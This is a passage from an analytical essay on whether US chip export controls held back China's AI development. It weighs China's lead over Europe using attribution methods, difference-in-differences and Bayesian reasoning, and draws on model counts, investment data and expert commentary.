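| Order of the changes | Units gained from free access | Units gained from more money |
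|---|---|---|
| Free access first | 20 (22%) | 70 (78%) |
| More money first | 90 (100%) | 0 (0%) |

If access comes first, China buys 20 more units before it runs out of money, and the controls account for 22 per cent of the lead. If the money comes first, China can't spend it on chips until the limit ends, so the controls account for 100 per cent of the same lead. Neither figure is more correct.

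Averaging the two orders gives 61 per cent for access and 39 per cent for money. Economists call this average the Shapley value and sometimes use it to divide shared costs fairly, but it doesn't predict the effect of a policy. If the United States lifted the limit and nothing else changed, China would close only 22 per cent of the gap.

The shares can add up to 100 per cent if combinations of causes also get a share, as they do for illnesses in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*. In the compute example, free access alone would get 22 per cent, money alone nothing, and the two together the other 78 per cent. This describes the situation accurately, but it doesn't show how much of the 78 per cent is due to the controls.

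There is a unique way to divide a country's lag among its causes only if each cause has the same effect regardless of the others. In the table of substitution, that is true only of the last row, where 20 more units of compute always add 10 to output, however many researchers a country has. It is unlikely to be true of AI developers, because a cluster adds more to the output of a team that knows how to use it.

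Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, cites the statistician Oscar Kempthorne's argument that dividing an outcome among causes that act together is meaningless. Levine recommends asking what a specific intervention would change. Even "eliminating obesity" is too vague, because diet, gene therapy and liposuction would affect mortality differently.

"Giving China access to chips" is also vague. The United States could allow Nvidia to sell its best chips to China, let TSMC make Huawei's designs, or let Chinese companies rent chips abroad without a licence. Direct sales would let Chinese companies build large training clusters at home, while a new American rule could cut off their access to rented chips. Letting TSMC make Huawei's chips would take longer to help, but could do more for China's own chip industry.

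## Does China's lead over these countries show that the controls are weak?

None of the comparison countries faced chip denial, yet by September 2026 China was ahead of all of them, provided that Google DeepMind counts as American. Many people take this as a sign that the controls are weak. Spelled out in full, their argument runs:

- If the controls were strong, they would have pushed China down to Europe's level or below it.
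- China is above Europe's level.
- Therefore, the controls are not strong.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is true. But the first premise, which people who make the argument rarely state, is doubtful.

### The hidden premise

Suppose again that China's best model scores 80 and Europe's best scores 60. The controls could have cost China many points without putting it behind Europe:

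*largest cost that keeps China ahead = China's score without the controls − Europe's score*

The first premise is true only if China would have scored close to Europe without the controls. If it would have scored 62, for example, losing 3 points would have put it behind Europe, so its lead would be good evidence that the controls did little harm. But if it would have scored 95, the controls could have lowered its score by 30 points and it would still be ahead.

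Europe's level in AI is also an odd standard for judging the controls. McGuire describes the goal of the 2022 restrictions as maximising America's advantage over China by making it harder for China to develop or run AI models at scale. The United States could achieve that even if China stayed ahead of France.

### How well China might have done without the controls

The best evidence that China would have been near Europe's level comes from around the time the controls began. Stanford's 2023 AI Index counted 16 significant machine-learning systems from the United States, 8 from the United Kingdom and 3 from China, according to BlueDot Impact's *State of AI in different countries*. On Epoch's index, Mistral was still slightly ahead of China in mid-2024. From these results alone, one could reasonably have expected China and Europe to stay about level.

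Given its resources, China could be expected to do better. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a Federal Reserve note (Haag 2025), reports venture capital investment in AI from 2012 to 2024, most of it made before the controls could have had much effect.

| Billions of dollars, 2012–2024 | All AI start-ups | Generative AI start-ups | AI computing start-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 598 | 36.4 | 51.9 |
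| China | 276 | 2.8 | 40.8 |
| European Union | 73 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| United Kingdom | 39 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Japan | 12 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Chinese start-ups raised about two and a half times as much as those in the EU and the United Kingdom combined. For generative AI alone, which includes chatbots, the two totals were almost equal. But these figures leave out what companies such as Alibaba spend on their own models, and most of what the Chinese state invests. Haag cites research finding that local government funds invested about $184 billion in nearly 10,000 AI-related companies over a decade, though corruption and poor choices may have wasted some of it.

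Without restrictions on chipmaking equipment, China might also have had a large supply of advanced domestic chips, which none of the comparison countries has. In 2019 the Netherlands, under American pressure, blocked the sale to SMIC of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which chipmakers need for the finest circuits. Christopher Miller argues in the AI Frontiers commentary that SMIC would otherwise have bought many more of these machines and probably become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. This restriction predates the October 2022 controls, but the later equipment rules extended it.

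Without the controls, China would therefore probably have been well above Europe by 2026, although the 2022 counts make this less certain. The size of that lead depends on how much its developers needed the chips they couldn't get.

### Whether chips were holding China back

In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said, "Money has never been the problem for us," and named the bans on advanced chips as the problem. His complaint is better evidence than most founders' complaints because his own hedge fund was paying for DeepSeek.

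Chan (2026) told a House committee that other Chinese developers were short of money as well as chips. Even Alibaba plans to spend an average of only about $18 billion a year on AI, less than a quarter of the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025. On this account, ending the controls would have helped Chinese developers, but not enough for them to match the American companies' computing power.

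Some evidence suggests that chips were not always scarce. Haag cites Chinese press reports from March 2025 that up to 80 per cent of China's newly built computing resources were idle. Local officials and companies looking for somewhere to invest during a property slump had built data centres that didn't meet the industry's standards. Many were in rural areas, where land and power are cheap but users have to wait longer for a response.

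Idle chips in the wrong place don't help a developer that needs one large, reliable cluster, so China could have had a surplus of bad data centres and a shortage of good ones. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after releasing its R1 model in January 2025, presumably because it couldn't meet demand. But the idle data centres suggest that some of the chips China lost to the controls would have been wasted too. If so, counting the missing chips overstates the damage. Miller suggests that the controls might have caused some of the waste by convincing state-owned companies to buy chips for political reasons, though he calls the evidence for this weak.

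Beijing's reluctance to import the H200 in 2026 is also weak evidence that China could manage without better chips. The Chinese companies that build the models were paying about three times the previous year's price for H200 servers. Their government, however, was willing to give up some progress in models for a stronger chip industry. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that a country trying to get the best models above all else would not turn down better hardware.

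Beijing's decision to turn the H200 away may itself be a result of the controls. Chan reports that the American restrictions of 2018 to 2023 led Chinese policymakers to prioritize self-sufficiency in chips. Without the controls, Beijing would have had less reason to refuse the H200. The refusal shows that lifting the controls in 2026 would have had a limited immediate effect, but it does not show that they had little effect from 2022 onwards.

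### Comparing changes instead of levels

China and Europe were different before the controls, so it might be fairer to compare how much each changed afterwards. This is the idea behind difference-in-differences:

*estimated effect = (China after − China before) − (others after − others before)*

The simplest comparison is the number of important models each country releases. Stanford HAI's 2023 report listed 3 from China and 8 from the United Kingdom, while its 2026 edition lists 30 from China and 1 from the United Kingdom for 2025. China's count rose by 27 and the United Kingdom's fell by 7, so the estimated effect of the controls is 34 extra Chinese models a year.

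But the editions disagree about China's output in 2024. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) counted 40 notable American models and 15 Chinese ones for that year. The 2026 edition counts 30 Chinese models for 2025 and reports that output fell in every major region, so its own count for China in 2024 must be above 30, more than twice the number first published. Epoch AI, which supplies the data for these recent editions, keeps adding older models to its database.

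Using a single series avoids this problem. Epoch AI keeps a running count of "large-scale" models, those that took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. Each published total appears to include the ones before it, so the figures below are the differences between successive totals. The last group contains every country the series doesn't list separately, including the EU's members, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states.

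| | Year to October 2022 | Year to September 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 3 | 86 | +83 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Other countries | 6 | 14 | +8 |

The estimated effect is 83 − 7, or 76 extra Chinese models a year. Taken literally, this estimate means that the controls produced most of China's large models and that China would have released only 10 without them.

The European figures are inconsistent even within Epoch's database. Epoch's text lists 42 large-scale models in total for the United Kingdom, while its data series shows about 9. The larger figure may include models that the series lists as multinational, which probably include Google DeepMind's. An earlier snapshot, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, listed 6 for the United Kingdom and 14 for the EU. China would still lead with any of these figures, because even 42 British models since 2019 are only half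 of what China released in the last year of the series.

The count also gives every model equal weight. Training GPT-4 took about 200 times the computing needed to qualify for this list, so most of the models on it are far from the frontier. A developer that releases one design in several sizes can add several entries in a day. China's total rose by about ten within roughly a week in September 2024, around the time Alibaba released Qwen2.5, which came in many sizes. A chip shortage would hardly prevent small training runs like these.

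### Why the estimate is wrong

Difference-in-differences works only if, without the policy, the treated country would have changed by the same amount as the others. China would almost certainly have pulled away from Europe anyway, because competitive models were becoming more expensive and China had more companies that could pay for them.

Suppose that training a competitive model cost $20 million in 2022 and that the cost then rose 2.5-fold a year, the rate estimated for earlier years. By 2025 it would cost about $310 million. A European company with $100 million could train one in 2022 but not in 2025, while a Chinese company with $600 million could train one in either year. Now suppose that the controls raise the price of computing in China by 50%, so that the $600 million buys only what $400 million buys elsewhere. The Chinese company gets a third less computing power, but it can still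 afford the 2025 model and the European company can't. A researcher who compared the two would see China pull ahead after the controls began and conclude that the controls had helped China.

Training trends fit this account. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* reports that the United States and China now account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch's list of notable models. European developers can still afford to train a model of a size that was impressive in 2022, but they have less reason to do so when they can download a better one for free.

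The table can illustrate the same problem. If China would have released 120 large models in the last year without the controls, then the controls reduced its total by 34. In that case, China would have gained 117 models without the controls, 110 more than the 7 that the other countries gained. The estimate of 76 is the sum of the controls' effect (−34) and this difference (110), and the method cannot separate them.

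The starting date is uncertain too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* argues that the controls took full effect only in October 2023, when the United States stopped sales of the H800. China had already released about 28 large models in the year before that. Counting from October 2023 lowers the estimate from 76 to 56, which is still positive and no more believable.

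### Whether the shortage made Chinese developers better

The large positive estimate could also mean that the controls really did help China. Brookings suggested this in January 2025, and Graylin and Rosenwasser think that denying China chips may have sped up its progress by forcing it to build cheaper models and give them away. They report that Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of the use of the platform's top models in 2026.

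Chinese developers have worked hard on efficiency. DeepSeek designed a method called sparse attention, which saves computing by comparing each word with only some of the earlier ones, and Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot built a model that stores its parameters as 4-bit numbers, which take a quarter of the space of the usual 16-bit ones. Chan says that efficiency is more central to research in China than in the United States, "largely out of necessity."

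But for the controls to have helped overall, this extra efficiency must outweigh the lost chips. If the controls cut a company's compute to a third, its engineers must get three times as much out of each chip as they would have with a full supply to make up for the loss. They would have had good reason to save compute anyway, since a company that needs half as many chips per user can serve twice as many users. American developers, for example, are also working on low-precision numbers.

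All four models in the August round of South Korea's national competition save computing by using only some of their parameters for each word, as DeepSeek's do. The Korean teams had few chips for reasons other than a ban, and a Chinese start-up with limited capital would have been under similar pressure without the controls. The shortage probably made Chinese developers somewhat more efficient, but much of that efficiency would have come anyway, and the gain seems unlikely to have made up for the lost chips. Liang evidently didn't think the shortage was helping DeepSeek.

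### How much China's lead should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. For the claim that the controls are weak, it is

*odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the controls are weak ÷ chance if they are strong)*

Suppose someone thinks the controls are equally likely to be weak or strong (odds of 1 to 1) and then learns that China is ahead of Europe. The probabilities below are invented.

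| Belief about China | Chance it leads Europe if the controls are weak | Chance if they are strong | Belief that they are weak, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong controls would pull it down to Europe's level | 95% | 20% | 83% |
| It would probably beat Europe either way | 95% | 85% | 53% |

Someone who assumes that strong controls would probably have kept China from beating Europe should become fairly confident, given China's lead, that the controls are weak. Someone who thinks China would probably beat Europe even under strong controls should raise their confidence that the controls are weak only from 50 to 53 per cent. Both reason correctly from the same observation, so their disagreement is about how well China would do under strong controls.

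Adding more countries doesn't help much, because China leads Europe, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf for largely the same reason. It has more researchers and larger technology companies than any of them. Someone who knows that China is ahead of Europe will hardly be surprised to learn that it is also ahead of Japan. It would therefore be a mistake for a person in the first row to treat the leads as four separate pieces of evidence, multiply the odds by 4.75 four times, and become more than 99 per cent sure that the controls are weak.

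China's share of the world's chips is more informative. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue from China, according to McGuire, while only about 10 per cent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up there. The two figures measure different things, and China's share might have fallen anyway because American companies were spending so much. If a fall this large had a 40 per cent chance of happening under weak controls and an 80 per cent chance under strong ones, someone who initially saw a 50 per cent chance that the controls were weak should lower that to 33 per cent. Learning that China is ahead of Europe should change the estimate much less.

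### The case that the controls hardly slowed Chinese models

People who think the controls had little effect on Chinese models mostly point to the narrow gap with American models rather than to Europe. Miller writes in his commentary that hardware limits have "not really" hindered the models, noting that Chinese developers stayed close behind American ones for three years while the controls were in force. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) found that the American lead had shrunk from more than a year to less than three months. If the controls were doing serious harm, one would expect the gap to grow as China used up its stockpiles and American companies built larger clusters.

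The trend in China's gap with the United States is better evidence than the comparison with Europe, because the American frontier advanced during the same boom and under the same rising costs. But the trend is less clear than it looked in mid-2025. On Epoch's index, the gap more than doubled between July 2024 and April 2026, and then Kimi K3 cut it by about half. Distillation from American models may also account for part of some Chinese models' scores. Even a steady or shrinking gap can be wider than it would have been without the controls.

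Miller doesn't think the controls failed. He credits them with holding back China's chipmaking and keeping Chinese cloud companies out of foreign markets, and says they may have made it harder for China to offer its models to many users. He also warned that the gap between models could grow over the next year or two as American clusters got larger.

Kumar goes further and says the controls have "barely slowed China down." He argues that China can make up for the extra cost of doing without advanced chips because its engineering, energy and infrastructure cost less and it is good at connecting many weaker chips into a powerful system. He adds that its government will pay extra for military and strategic uses, and that many of the applications China wants to lead in, such as medical imaging, logistics and robotics, can use simpler models that run on chips it can make itself.

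Kumar is probably right about many of those applications, and Europe's lag in frontier models isn't relevant to them. At the frontier, though, higher costs can limit the size of the model a company can train. Kumar's example of Huawei's giant systems also depends on how many Huawei can build. McGuire calculates that even on very optimistic assumptions, Huawei will make fewer than 5,000 of its CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 comparable ones.

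China's progress so far has also depended on foreign hardware. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that more than 90 per cent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western chips. The first one reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips came out in January 2024. The quality of Chinese models is therefore better evidence that developers could get enough American chips, legally or otherwise, than that they could do without them.

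### The case that the controls reduced China's total compute

Lennart Heim and Chris McGuire both think the controls have worked, and they judge them mainly by how much computing power China has. In a RAND commentary, Heim compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many products at once or supply a large market. Similarly, China can put enough chips into a few important training runs but has too few to support many leading developers, test many ideas or serve users around the world. At the time, Heim put the American share of the world's compute at 77 per cent and China's at 12.

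On this view, a good Chinese model is unsurprising. Heim predicted in spring 2025 that China would probably match American models that year, but still supported the controls. China fell short of this prediction. In data that Epoch AI published at the end of the year, the best Chinese model scored 145.3 and the best American one 154.0.

McGuire thinks more chips would let Chinese developers catch up much faster. He calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Nobody has been able to test this because so few H200s arrived. McGuire also notes that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones do, and he attributes this mainly to a lack of chips. Chan's testimony suggests that a lack of money explains part of the difference, and the falling cash flow of Chinese internet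 companies in 2026 makes this more likely.

A critic could object that Heim and McGuire's measure is bound to make the controls look good, because restricting chips naturally reduces their number. Having fewer chips matters only if it affects what China can do with AI. The objection is partly fair, because defenders of the controls do need to show an effect on the models or on how many people can use them. But limiting China's ability to run AI at scale was part of the original goal, as McGuire describes it, and DeepSeek's restrictions on its own service are a small example of such an effect.

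Heim's commentary offers better evidence that the controls are weak than Europe's results do. Heim lists several failures besides the loophole for the A800 and H800. Chinese companies stockpiled high-bandwidth memory after news of coming restrictions got out, and the dies that TSMC illicitly made for Huawei were equivalent to roughly a million H100s by Heim's estimate, more than Epoch's median estimate for all smuggled chips. Chatham House adds that demand for AI is growing so fast that some dealers will always be willing to break the rules for profit. These failures show directly that the controls leaked, however well Europe's models perform.

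Leaky controls can still have a large effect. Heim thinks the controls have "substantially slowed" China despite everything on his list. Chan agrees that they slowed China's AI development in the near term, but expects they may speed up its chip industry in the long run.

### What China's lead does refute

The comparison refutes one claim, that chip denial takes a country out of contention. Kumar says that supporters of the controls assume China cannot succeed in AI without advanced chips. After about four years under the controls as the United States enforced them, China was four to seven months behind the frontier and had several strong developers, while no comparison country had more than one developer near China's level.

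Blablová and Rahman say that the restrictions make frontier models much more expensive for China but don't prevent it from training them. Heim never claimed that the restrictions prevent this either. All three were writing in 2025, after DeepSeek's success had made that claim hard to defend.
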